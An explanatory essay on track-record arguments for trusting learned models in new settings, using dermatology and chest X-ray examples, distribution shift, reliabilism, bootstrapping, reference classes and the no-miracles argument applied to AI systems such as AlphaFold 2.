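# Track Records as Grounds for Trusting Learned Models in New Domains

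## What a track-record argument claims

A track-record argument infers from the past success of a model or method that it will succeed in cases nobody has yet checked. The track record is the count of successes and failures in cases where someone compared the output with an answer reached independently. Such arguments are common. In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton (2000) gives the calibration of instruments and the trust people place in witnesses as examples. Another is persistence forecasting, which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. People can judge how far to rely on it by looking up how often it has been right. According to Lipton, calling a method reliable means proposing a physical hypothesis that its output correlates with the state of the world. Evidence can bear on that hypothesis just as it bears on whether metals expand when heated.

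These arguments are important for learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from rules a person wrote. An engineer can explain from physics why a mercury thermometer works, but for many learned models nobody can give a comparable explanation, and the track record is most of the evidence a prospective user has.

### The form of the argument

Take an invented case. At hospital A, a learned model takes in photographs of patients' skin and outputs a diagnosis for each. Dermatologists diagnosed 1,000 of the same patients without seeing the model's output, and the model was right on 980 of them. Hospital B, in another city, is short of dermatologists and wants to use the model too. Nobody has checked it there. The case for going ahead runs like this:

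1. The model gave the right diagnosis in 980 of the 1,000 cases checked at hospital A.
2. The cases at hospital B are like those at hospital A in whatever affects whether the model is right.
3. So the model will probably be right about as often at hospital B.

Premise 1 is a count. It could be false, since the dermatologists may have made some mistakes, but the hospital can recheck its files. Premise 2 concerns patients for whom nobody has checked the model's output, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. If hospital B were replaced by a veterinary clinic, premise 1 would still be true, but the conclusion would be implausible. If it were replaced by another ward of hospital A, with the same cameras and similar patients, the conclusion would look fairly safe. A larger count would not make a doubtful premise 2 more credible by itself. With 100,000 checked cases at hospital A, the managers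 would know the model's success rate there very precisely, but they would know little more about hospital B unless the extra patients were more like the patients at hospital B.

"Whatever affects whether the model is right" is also vaguer than it looks. A dermatologist comparing the two hospitals would think of age, skin colour and the diseases going round, but the model may depend on something else entirely. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, recounts a well-known case in which a model trained to tell wolves from huskies used snow in the background as its sign of a wolf. A wolf photographed on grass was therefore a different kind of case for the model, even though a zoologist would see no relevant difference.

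### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers have a more exact version of premise 2, which starts from how they build a model. In supervised learning, the usual set-up for a task like this one, developers collect examples that pair an input with its right answer, in this case a photograph with a dermatologist's diagnosis. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the answers. Success on these examples proves little about how the model will do on new ones, because a deep neural network (a model built from many layers of simple connected units) can fit pure noise closely and then fail on the next batch, as Grote and colleagues point out.

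Developers train the model on one part of the data, the training set, and then run the finished model on the rest, the held-out test set. Strictly speaking, they can use a test set only once. If they try ten versions and keep whichever scores best on the test set, that version's score will tend to overstate how well it performs on new examples, because they used the same score to choose it.

The 1,000 checked cases at hospital A are a test set in this sense, provided that nobody used them to build or pick the model. If they are also a random and independent draw from the hospital's cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, limits how likely their success rate is to be far from the true rate. The probability that the success rate on *n* cases misses the true rate by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points, this is about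 1.3%. The guarantee applies before the hospital draws its sample, and the success rate on an unlucky sample can still miss by more than the margin.

The guarantee also applies only to hospital A. A distribution describes how likely different inputs and answers are, and each hospital has its own, depending on its mix of moles and rashes, its camera and its lighting. Cases are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution on which a model earned its record and the one where people will use it. Grote and colleagues stress that the classical theory offers no guarantee once there is a shift. The model may still do well, but the test at hospital A no longer gives a statistical reason to expect it.

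Shifts have many causes. Hospital B may use a different camera or see older patients. The link between signs and diseases can also change, as when the COVID-19 virus mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their value as predictors. Using a model can also cause a shift, as when a government bases its lockdown policy on an epidemic forecast and so changes the epidemic. Several changes tend to occur together. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, describes a skin-lesion model whose developers moved it from a collection of mostly moles to one of smartphone photographs, mostly of basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on each diagnosis, fell by 14.6 percentage points. Because the camera and the mix of diagnoses changed at the same time, the test could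 not show how much each contributed to the fall.

### Two moves between hospitals

The medical literature has cases similar to the invented example. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, trained a network on photographs from two Korean emergency departments to tell apart hives, shingles and cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the skin. It correctly classified 586 of 600 images held out of training, or about 98%. The team had used those 600 images to decide which version of the model to keep, so they do not count this result as an independent test. Without changing the model further, they then tested it on 100 photographs from a third hospital, and it classified 96 correctly.

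The record carried over to those 100 photographs, but the team had searched the third hospital's files for patients with one of the three confirmed diagnoses and kept only images in which the lesion was central and in focus. Premise 2 held for the test because the researchers had selected cases that would make it hold. A real emergency department also sees contact dermatitis, drug eruptions and many other conditions. The model cannot answer "none of these", so it would put every such patient into one of its three categories. Whether premise 2 holds for the third hospital's unselected emergency patients remains open, and Lee and colleagues say plainly that nobody should use the model as a stand-alone triage tool.

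In other cases premise 2 has failed. *NeuroPlast*, another paper from 2026, tested a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna, unchanged, on images from Barcelona. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%. The share of melanomas the model caught, already poor in Vienna at 45.2%, fell to 18.6%. Both collections were close-up images taken through a dermatoscope, a skin magnifier, so a manager comparing their descriptions might well have called them alike. The same paper tested a chest X-ray model whose accuracy on images of children in Guangzhou, 97.9%, almost matched the record in the invented example. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy was 79.5%. It still caught nearly all the pneumonia there, but it also wrongly found pneumonia in about four of every ten healthy chests.

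### Whose record?

All of these figures describe particular models. In arguments about whether to trust AI, people often confuse one model's record with the record of a whole family of models or of a method of inquiry.

Suppose that hospital B's managers have no figures for this model and argue instead that it should do well because deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, has done well on skin images. They could cite an earlier network, mentioned by Lee and colleagues, that was trained on roughly 130,000 images and matched board-certified dermatologists at a two-way classification of skin cancer. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks a record of this sort is worth very little. Nobody can work out deep learning's success rate, because the countless failed attempts to train a reliable model go unreported. Duede also argues that the failures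 of other models should count no more against a particular model than in its favour; scientists examine the accuracy of the particular model they are using.

The complaint about missing failures seems right. The other point is probably too strong, since a buyer with no test results has good reason to ask how often products of this type disappoint. The family's record is most useful, though, for premise 2. Checking at hospital A can't show how often skin models lose accuracy when moved to another hospital, or by how much, but other models' results can at least suggest what to expect. This part of the family's record is thin. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, researchers in the field most often train and test on splits of a single dataset, which leads them to overestimate performance.

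Methods of inquiry have track records too. Scientists explain what they observe by proposing a hidden structure that would cause it, then test the proposal with more observations. Reasoning from effects back to hidden structure is called retroduction. Lipton's example is the cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. Physicists see the trail and infer an electron that they cannot see. Retroduction has worked well in physics, chemistry and biology, and researchers now use it on neural networks. Lee and colleagues used it on a small scale to investigate why their model had gone wrong on four images. They made heat maps of the regions that most influenced each output. In three of the four, the highlighted region lay mostly outside the lesion. It fell on ordinary skin in one image, on a toenail and the edge of the picture in another, and on clothing in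 the third. They suggest that background cues may have contributed to the errors, but note that the maps do not establish the cause.

Someone who trusts explanation by hidden structure partly because it worked on gases and cells is also making a track-record argument. Trained networks are the new domain in this argument, as hospital B was for the skin model. Its second premise is that networks resemble gases and cells in whatever makes this kind of explanation succeed. The conclusion of one argument can easily be true when the other's is false. For example, the skin model might fail badly at hospital B, and researchers who examine its internals might still find out exactly why.

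### Hume's problem and six responses

Premise 2 raises the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Hume uses the example of bread in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). The bread I ate before nourished me, so I expect the same of the next loaf, which is "in appearance, similar". This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure logic cannot prove this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and that snow tomorrow tastes of salt or burns like fire. Experience cannot prove it without circularity, because every argument from experience assumes it. Hume thought that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted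 to know what justifies the inferences we draw from it.

Hume's problem applies to hospital A next Tuesday just as much as to hospital B. By itself, then, it gives no reason to be warier of the move between hospitals than of carrying on as before, and yet some wariness about the move is plainly sensible. An account of track records has to explain the difference. Six views bear on it:

- An independently checked record is itself good evidence of future success. This is Lipton's view, on condition that the record would have looked different had the method been unreliable.
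- Success shows that a model has captured real structure. According to the no-miracles argument, long success would be a miracle if the theory or model were not roughly right about its subject.
- Explaining by hidden structure works only because the world happens to suit it. That is a contingent fact, meaning one that could have been false, and it may not hold in every domain.
- Facts about each domain license the inferences people draw there, so whoever wants to rely on the model at hospital B needs to know things about hospital B.
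- One should follow whichever method has the best record without assuming that it is reliable. The name for choosing or weighting methods in this way is meta-induction.
- A record is not enough when the model is opaque, that is, when people cannot interpret the steps that lead from its input to its output. Duede defends this view for deep learning, while accepting that scientists can be justified in relying on such models on other grounds.

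## The view that a checked record is itself good evidence

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the view its best-known form in 1979. He noticed that guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs and usually lead to the truth. He concluded that reliability makes the difference. This broke with a tradition of looking for justification in things a person can find by reflection. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, traces that tradition back to Descartes. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know why a process works, so people could have justified beliefs about trees long before anybody understood the eye.

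Reliabilism appeals to users of learned models, but reliability alone doesn't seem to be enough. Laurence BonJour, a critic of the view, imagined a man called Norman whose clairvoyant hunches are always right. Norman has never checked them and has no evidence that he has any such power. He has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. The simplest form of reliabilism implies that his belief is justified, which strikes most people as wrong. Goldman later replied that Norman has evidence against having the power, because if he had it, some of his earlier hunches would have checked out by now and he would have noticed. Beddor finds this reply attractive, though it brings evidence back into a theory that was meant to do without it.

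A hospital that installs an untested model that happens to be excellent is in Norman's position. It needs a reason to think the model is reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't supply one, but Lipton does by arguing that a checked record is good evidence of reliability.

### Would the checks have exposed a bad method?

Lipton regards judging any method by its past, including persistence forecasting, as ordinary induction. He separates strong inductions from weak ones with the tracking test, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In a strong inference, if the conclusion had been false, the evidence would have been different, so the person would not have drawn that conclusion. Koplik spots, a rash inside the mouth, are good evidence of measles because a child without measles would not have them. A hot dinner is poor evidence that Lipton put it in the oven, because his wife would have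 done it if he hadn't. Biased collecting also fails the test, because a researcher whose assistants hide any white ravens will see only black ones whether or not all ravens are black.

The hypothetical record at hospital A, 980 right out of 1,000, does well by this standard. Suppose the model were right on only 80% of that hospital's cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a score at least 18 points off the true rate would be less than one in a billion billion billion, so the dermatologists would almost certainly have discovered the lower accuracy.

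The record tracks the model's success rate, though, not the truth of any particular diagnosis. If the model were wrong about the next patient, its results for the previous 1,000 would be the same. The record therefore supports the next diagnosis indirectly, through the success rate.

Lipton concedes that his test is too simple, partly because a strong induction can have a false conclusion. According to Salerno's *Truth-tracking and the Problem of Reflective Knowledge*, Jonathan Vogel made a strong and more general case in 2000 against theories of knowledge that rely on tracking. One difficulty concerns people's knowledge that their own beliefs are not false. Someone who wrongly believed that it was raining would also believe that they were not mistaken. So the belief "I'm not mistaken about the rain" fails the test, even for a person standing in a downpour. This is a problem for tracking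 as a complete theory of knowledge, but it matters less here, because checks can reveal when the claim "this instrument is reliable" is false.

### Using induction to defend induction

Hume would object that projecting any record into the future assumes what it needs to prove. Lipton answers by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular when people have no reason to accept a premise unless they already accept the conclusion. The simplest example is "P, therefore P". An argument is rule-circular when its premises are independent of its conclusion, but the inference relies on a rule whose reliability is in question. "Induction has worked, so it will go on working" is rule-circular because people can know that induction has worked without assuming that it will go on working, but they need induction to infer the second from the first.

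Some philosophers think this distinction clears the argument of the charge of circularity. Lipton doesn't, since a circular rule might be just as bad as a circular premise. He asks whether anyone can learn anything from the argument. A sceptic who rejects every induction can't, because they will reject this one as well. But most people already reason inductively, and they might have found that induction had a poor record. They found a fairly good one (he cites human survival), and that should count as some evidence for them, just as a good calibration does.

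Lipton also considers a subtler worry, that checking induction's record is not a real test, because if induction were unreliable, its past failures would be no guide to its future. He replies that a bad record would have led people to stop trusting induction and become agnostic, and that this is enough to make a good record informative. The reply seems sound for anyone who already gives induction some credit. It doesn't answer Hume's question of what entitles them to do so, and Lipton says he has no solution to that problem that fully satisfies him.

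Most of this difficulty disappears when we assess a learned model. The managers of hospital B use induction to judge the model, and their reasoning doesn't assume that the model is reliable. But the reasoning can become circular again if the checker is too similar to what it checks. Suppose that three identical computers run the same calculations, and that if one disagrees, the system follows the other two. This would catch a fault in one machine, but not a mistake in a program that all three were running. Developers who use one learned model to mark another's answers run the same risk if both models learned from the same flawed data.

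### Outputs that nobody checked

The worst way to build a track record is to count outputs as successes because one already trusts the source, which Lipton calls self-certification. An instrument's past accuracy is a good reason to rely on it only if someone has established that accuracy independently.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* describes how Vogel turned this kind of reasoning into an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's petrol gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so. One day she sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. Simple reliabilism counts her belief about the reading as justified, and also her belief about the tank, because the gauge is in fact reliable. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day for weeks without ever looking in the tank, collects a perfect record, and infers that the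 gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

The problem remains even without the last, inductive step. If Roxanne knew in advance that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from a single reading that it was always right. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can justify a person's beliefs before the person has justification for thinking the source reliable.

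Titelbaum argues that Roxanne has set up a "no-lose investigation". She starts with no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She knows that her procedure will justify that belief if the gauge is reliable, and that it can't give her evidence against the belief. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing made-up ones if he doesn't. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true, because he would hear such stories either way.

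Tracking explains why Roxanne's perfect record is no evidence that the gauge works, since she would have written down the same record if the gauge had been broken. Lipton takes this as a reason not to define good inference by success rates alone, because a self-certifying argument can be worthless even if it starts from true premises and uses a generally reliable form of inference.

It matters that the dermatologists at hospital A gave their diagnoses without seeing the model's. If they had seen the model's diagnosis first and tended to go along with it when unsure, some of its errors would have been recorded as successes. No hospital would score a model against its own outputs, but it is easy to make weaker versions of that mistake like this one.

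However, Titelbaum reports an argument by James Van Cleve that any theory that forbids all bootstrapping will be open to scepticism. If nobody may rely on a source before having grounds to think it reliable, the dermatologists' diagnoses need checking too, perhaps against biopsies, and then so do the biopsies. In practice, people stop at a source they have no particular reason to doubt. That is reasonable, but it means a checked record is only as reliable as the source it was checked against.

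### British ravens and Arctic ravens

The conclusions considered so far are about cases like those checked. Lipton gives an example of a conclusion about different cases. Every raven observed in Britain is black, but it would be unsafe to infer that Arctic ravens are black too. If Arctic ravens were white, it would be because of their local environment, and British ravens would still be black. The British observations therefore don't track the colour of Arctic ravens.

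The same reasoning applies to hospital B. Suppose the model will fail there because the hospital's camera makes red skin look brown. It would still have scored 980 out of 1,000 at hospital A, so the record is no evidence against this kind of failure. The skin-cancer model in *NeuroPlast* was more than 16 points less accurate in Barcelona than in Vienna, and its Vienna score would have been the same whatever the conditions in Barcelona.

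But the record is still some evidence at hospital B. Suppose the developers had mislabelled shingles as hives throughout the training data. The model would have made the same mistake at hospital A, and the dermatologists there would have caught it if they saw enough cases of shingles. A record from one place is evidence against causes of failure that would also have operated there, but not against causes peculiar to the new place. The same goes for trusting a witness. A person's honesty about some matters is a guide to their honesty about others if, as Lipton puts it, someone who was going to lie now would have lied before, which assumes that a person's dishonesty carries over from one matter to another.

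To use the test this way, the managers have to know something about what could go wrong at hospital B and why. Lipton accepts this and says that background beliefs help determine what would track what. But those beliefs are not part of the record, so the view is less self-sufficient than it first appeared.

### When a record of failure expires

Records of failure have the same limits. The best-known argument from failure is the pessimistic induction, which Lipton calls the disaster argument. Scientists once believed in crystalline spheres, phlogiston and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Those theories turned out to be false, though some had predicted successfully for years. The argument's conclusion is that today's theories are probably false too.

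His first reply is that successive theories contradict each other. If the present theory were true, its predecessors would still be false, so their falsity is no sign that the present one is false. He recognizes that this reply is inadequate, because a liar's latest story may contradict his earlier ones, yet his past lies are still a good reason to doubt it. They show that he is dishonest, which is likely to affect what he says next. The pessimist about science can likewise argue that past failures show scientists are not very good at finding the truth, and that they will fail again for that reason.

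Lipton has two answers to this stronger version. First, scientists work by proposing theories, testing them and throwing out the ones that fail, so even very competent scientists would produce many false theories. Second, scientists now have far more data and better instruments, and they know what was wrong with the old theories. Even if they used to be incompetent, it would be hasty to infer that they still are. The pessimist can ask why, if this process of trial and error leads to truth, it hasn't done so already. Lipton answers that most scientific work is recent and that early failure is what one would expect.

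If change is a reason to discount old failures, it is also a reason to discount old successes. Lipton is consistent about this. He also thinks the no-miracles argument is weak, because it only repeats evidence scientists already had. If a developer retrains a model every month, a failure or success in January may be weak evidence about the June version unless its cause has persisted. For example, if the January version failed because its training data contained no children, and the June data still contain none, the old failure is just as relevant to the June version.

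### Computational reliabilism and the comparison with drugs

Two recent accounts adapt reliabilism to learned models. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán defends what he calls computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to give true outputs most of the time, which Durán explicitly says is more than a track record. He thinks people should judge whether an algorithm has this propensity by using "reliability indicators", none of which requires them to see inside it. Some are technical, such as validation against data from earlier patients. Others concern whether experts built the algorithm in line with established science, or whether the scientific community has examined and accepted its outputs.

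Durán's main example of why a good score is not enough is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on over 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network separated the groups very well, scoring 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to about 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come just from memorising noise. Durán argues that these results do not justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. Being a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to research on either.

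He is surely right about the conclusion, though the tracking test nearly establishes it without the extra indicators. The record showed that the network could sort one collection of photographs by legal status. If the two groups differed in some incidental way, such as facial expression, the network could have scored just as high even if facial structure had no link to crime.

Another of his cases is harder to handle by looking at scores. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a network for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but according to Durán, doctors expect such a prediction to assume that everyone receives the same standard of care, and the network's predictions reflected differences in the care that patients had received. If a hospital sent asthmatics home because of those predictions, it would be removing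 care that had helped make them true. A check against past outcomes would have counted the predictions as successes, so someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see the danger.

Durán admits that he has no rule for weighing the indicators or for settling conflicts between them, so his account works better as a list of things to ask about than as a test that a model could pass or fail. It also differs from the simple view that a record suffices, because it considers agreement with established science, which is not part of a record. Unlike Duede, he does not think that people need to be able to interpret the model's steps.

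Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* starts from the philosopher Alex John London's observation that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs work. People already run such trials on learned models. In one, researchers assigned about 80,000 women attending breast screening either to two human readers or to a human reader working with an AI system. Early results, published in 2023, showed similar rates of cancer detection and a much lighter workload for staff.

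Ratti and Zuchowski think that the more useful lesson comes from what a drug trial actually establishes. On the account they adopt, from London and Jonathan Kimmelman, researchers never show that a molecule works, full stop. They show that it works at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, for certain patients and with certain outcomes in view. They find the limits by varying these conditions until the benefit disappears. The whole package is an "intervention ensemble". The equivalent for machine learning would be a "learning ensemble", which records three kinds of thing:

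- the conditions under which the model works, including who uses it, on what hardware and with what data;
- how well it performs, and why the developers chose that measure of performance;
- what it is for, since a model built to inform a doctor's decision may not be safe to make the decision.

They then ask two separate questions, whether the model works within its ensemble and whether a new setting falls inside the ensemble's limits. They hold that if both answers are yes, people can safely infer that the model will be reliable in the new setting.

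This improves on a bare success rate, because the managers of hospital B then know what to compare. But somebody has to decide which conditions to record. The developers of the model that told wolves from huskies by the snow could have recorded the breed, the camera and the time of day, but not whether there was snow. The search for limits is the part of the drug analogy that would help most here. A developer who swaps cameras and backgrounds until the model fails will learn more about where it can be used than one who only describes the conditions under which it succeeded.

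### Which cases to count

Both accounts depend on being right "most of the time", which only makes sense relative to some range of cases. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against Goldman. Smith, for example, looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produced her belief can be correctly described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday afternoon, and these have different success rates.

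For learned models the same problem appears as the choice of a reference class, the set of past cases over which someone counts the successes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every patient at hospital A had either a harmless mole or a melanoma, and that the 980 successes broke down like this:

| Cases counted | Number | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 980 | 98.0% |
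| Patients with a harmless mole | 950 | 945 | 99.5% |
| Patients with melanoma | 50 | 35 | 70.0% |
| Outputs of "mole" | 960 | 945 | 98.4% |
| Outputs of "melanoma" | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |

Each rate is a true description of the same record. A patient with melanoma would be badly misled by the figure of 98%.

One response is to let common sense decide which process produced a belief. Beddor describes a study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For twelve of the sixteen questions, more than half of the participants used the same verb. Another response comes from Jack Lyons, who leaves the choice to cognitive science and says that two beliefs come from the same process if the mind went through the same steps, with the same settings for things like attention. These proposals may work for Smith, but they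 are little help with a doctor reading a diagnosis from a screen, whose mind does much the same thing whether the photograph was sharp or blurred. They would put all the doctor's beliefs of this kind under one process, "believing what the model outputs". Across all the images anyone could feed it, including pictures of carpets, the model would nearly always be wrong, yet it seems absurd to conclude that nobody at hospital A may rely on it for moles.

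James Beebe proposed a statistical rule, which is roughly to keep dividing the cases as long as some factor makes a difference to the success rate. Dutant and Olsson prove that this approach either fails to pick out a definite class or makes reliability the same as truth. The second outcome occurs because, with enough dividing, each class contains only cases that the model got right or only cases that it got wrong, so "the process was reliable" means no more than "the answer was correct".

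Narrow classes also give less precise estimates because they contain fewer cases. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for all 1,000 cases and about 19 points for the 50 melanomas alone.

A sensible compromise is to count cases whose inputs resemble the present one and in which the model either gave a similar answer or should have. If the model outputs "melanoma", a doctor would look at comparable photographs that it labelled melanoma and at those in which it missed a melanoma. She has to decide which photographs are comparable before she sees the results, because otherwise she could pick the set with the best score. Even then, photographs that look alike to her may differ in something the model depends on, in which case she has chosen the wrong set.

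Durán doesn't resolve this. He borrows a definition on which a reliable instrument does well over "an appropriate range of cases", and he allows that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose outputs in South Korea and Denmark often failed to match local doctors' judgements. But he offers no way to tell in advance where an algorithm stops being reliable. Ratti and Zuchowski do better because they require developers to establish and report this boundary. Developers must still choose which conditions to list, though, and that choice raises the same problem.

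The problem is serious for Goldman because his theory needs one correct reference class for every belief. A hospital can use several, as long as it matches each to a decision. The choice of reference class also affects which success rates stay the same when the model moves to a new hospital. Suppose that one patient in five at hospital B has melanoma, instead of one in twenty, and that the model does as well on each disease as before. Its overall success rate will fall from 98% to about 93.6%, because melanoma, which it gets wrong more often, now makes up more of its cases. The share of its "melanoma" outputs that are correct will rise from 87.5% to about 97%. The managers could have predicted both changes from hospital A's record, but only if that record gave the results for each disease separately.

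## The view that success shows a model has captured real structure

A model's checked record at hospital A is no evidence against causes of failure found only at hospital B. One way to learn more about how it will do at B is to ask why it succeeded at A. If it succeeded because it learned how skin diseases really look, it should do well wherever they look the same, even where nobody has checked it. This reasoning comes from the debate over scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are at least roughly true, even in their claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons.

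### The no-miracles argument

*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) traces the no-miracles argument to the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam, who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. A badly wrong theory might make one correct prediction by luck, but it is hard to believe that it would make many precise ones. Smart called such a run of luck a coincidence, and Putnam called it a miracle. A better explanation seems to be that the theory is roughly true. For example, satellite navigation depends on relativity, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites that technology's success as a good reason to think relativity is approximately true.

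Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, divides the reasoning into two steps. The first goes from a theory's success so far to its empirical adequacy, which is being right about everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. The second goes from empirical adequacy to truth. Hospital B's managers need only something like the first step, because they want correct diagnoses, however the model produces them. Hidden structure matters to them only if it gives them further reason to expect correct diagnoses.

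### The base-rate fallacy

In its probabilistic form, the argument has two premises: a theory is likely to succeed if it is approximately true, and unlikely to succeed if it isn't. The conclusion is that a successful theory is probably approximately true.

This doesn't follow, as Colin Howson and others have pointed out. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be about one true alarm and 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Ignoring how rare the disease is would be a base-rate fallacy. A theory's success is like the positive test. To interpret it, we need the prior probability that the theory is true, which is its probability before we take the success into account. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation, where T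 means that the theory is approximately true and S that it is successful:

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

Sprenger applies the theorem to the first of his two steps. He assumes that an empirically adequate theory always succeeds and that an inadequate one succeeds a quarter of the time, since false theories like Newtonian mechanics are often very useful. By his formula, a successful theory is then probably adequate only if its prior probability of being adequate was above one in five. (He prints one in three, which seems to be a slip.) The argument therefore won't persuade someone who starts at 5%, and starting at 50% already grants the realist a great deal.

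### Taking the prior from a field's record

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed supplying the missing prior by looking at how often theories in the same field succeed. In 2024 Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel extended this frequency-based version of the no-miracles argument to AI. They replaced "the theory is approximately true" with "the system accurately represents its target", and counted successful AI systems in science instead of successful theories.

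They illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers for scientific theories, and it works the same way for AI systems. Suppose an accurate system has a 0.9 chance of success and an inaccurate one has a 0.1 chance. If *p* is the share of systems in the field that are accurate, the field's overall success rate *f* is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*f* − 0.1) / 0.8. When *f* is 0.3, the prior *p* is 0.25, and Bayes' theorem gives a successful system a 0.75 probability of being accurate. Success can therefore make accuracy likely even in a field where most attempts fail.

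The result is very sensitive to the field's success rate, though. The table shows 1,600 hypothetical systems in each of two fields, with the same chances of success as before.

| | Field with a 30% success rate | Field with a 15% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate systems | 400 | 100 |
| Inaccurate systems | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Accurate systems that succeed | 360 | 90 |
| Inaccurate systems that succeed | 120 | 150 |
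| Share of successful systems that are accurate | 75% | 37.5% |

Halving the success rate cuts the prior from 0.25 to 0.0625, and a successful system goes from probably accurate to probably inaccurate. The two are equally likely at a success rate of 18%. The reference-class problem arises again, because someone has to decide whether to group AlphaFold 2, for example, with all scientific uses of deep learning or only with programs that predict protein structure. Duede's complaint about unreported failures also matters. If researchers left out one failed attempt for every attempt they reported, an apparent success rate of 30% would really be 15%.

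A more basic problem is that nobody has measured the 0.1. People can count how many systems succeed, but they would also see a 30% success rate if no system were accurate and inaccurate systems succeeded 30% of the time. If we replace the 0.1 with Sprenger's one in four, the same 30% gives a prior of about 0.08 and a posterior of only 0.23. We can therefore get a prior from the field's record only if we already accept that inaccurate systems rarely succeed, which anti-realists dispute.

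Sprenger thinks other facts about a discipline can help. In his fuller model, a theory's prior is 1/(*j* + 1), where *j* is the number of rival theories that would satisfy the same constraints and fit the same data but predict different results in future experiments. Nobody can count these rivals directly, but a long period without major theory change suggests that there are few. He borrows this idea from Ludwig Fahrbach, who argues that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950 and that fundamental theories, such as the periodic table and evolution, have been stable since then. Deep learning does badly by this standard because training can often produce many models that score equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification.

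### AlphaFold 2

Besides adapting the arithmetic, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel had to address a difference between theories, which consist of statements that can be true, and networks, which consist mostly of numbers. They argue that accuracy is a more general notion than truth, since a map isn't a statement but can be accurate about the length of the Nile. They also deny that representing something requires intentions. On the leading naturalistic theories of the mind, parts of a brain represent things because of their causes, structure or function, and parts of a network might do so for the same reasons.

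Their main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the field's 2020 blind competition, its median error for the protein's backbone was under one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. The program first compares the sequence with evolutionarily related ones to estimate which parts of the protein lie close together. It then refines this estimate into a full structure. It is hard to see how the program could do so well if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for example by allowing geometrically impossible shapes.

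This argument is persuasive about the shapes but less so about how AlphaFold 2 gets from sequence to shape, because a program might rely on statistical regularities among related proteins without representing the physics of folding. Its designers also built in some of its geometry, so we don't need its success to know that this structure is there. Rowbottom and his colleagues accept that the program's opacity hides much of what it has learned. They claim only that the AI argument is as good as the traditional one, and they allow that an anti-realist could use the AI case to discredit both.

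### GraphCast and quasi-representations

Philosophers disagree about whether networks represent their targets at all. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, explains that this matters because, on the dominant view of scientific models, people can learn about a thing from a model only if the model represents it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that deep learning models do represent their targets, but in a highly idealised way. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares them with the toy models scientists use and thinks they can succeed despite a lack of similarity to their targets. If she is right, it is not surprising when a model succeeds without closely resembling its target.

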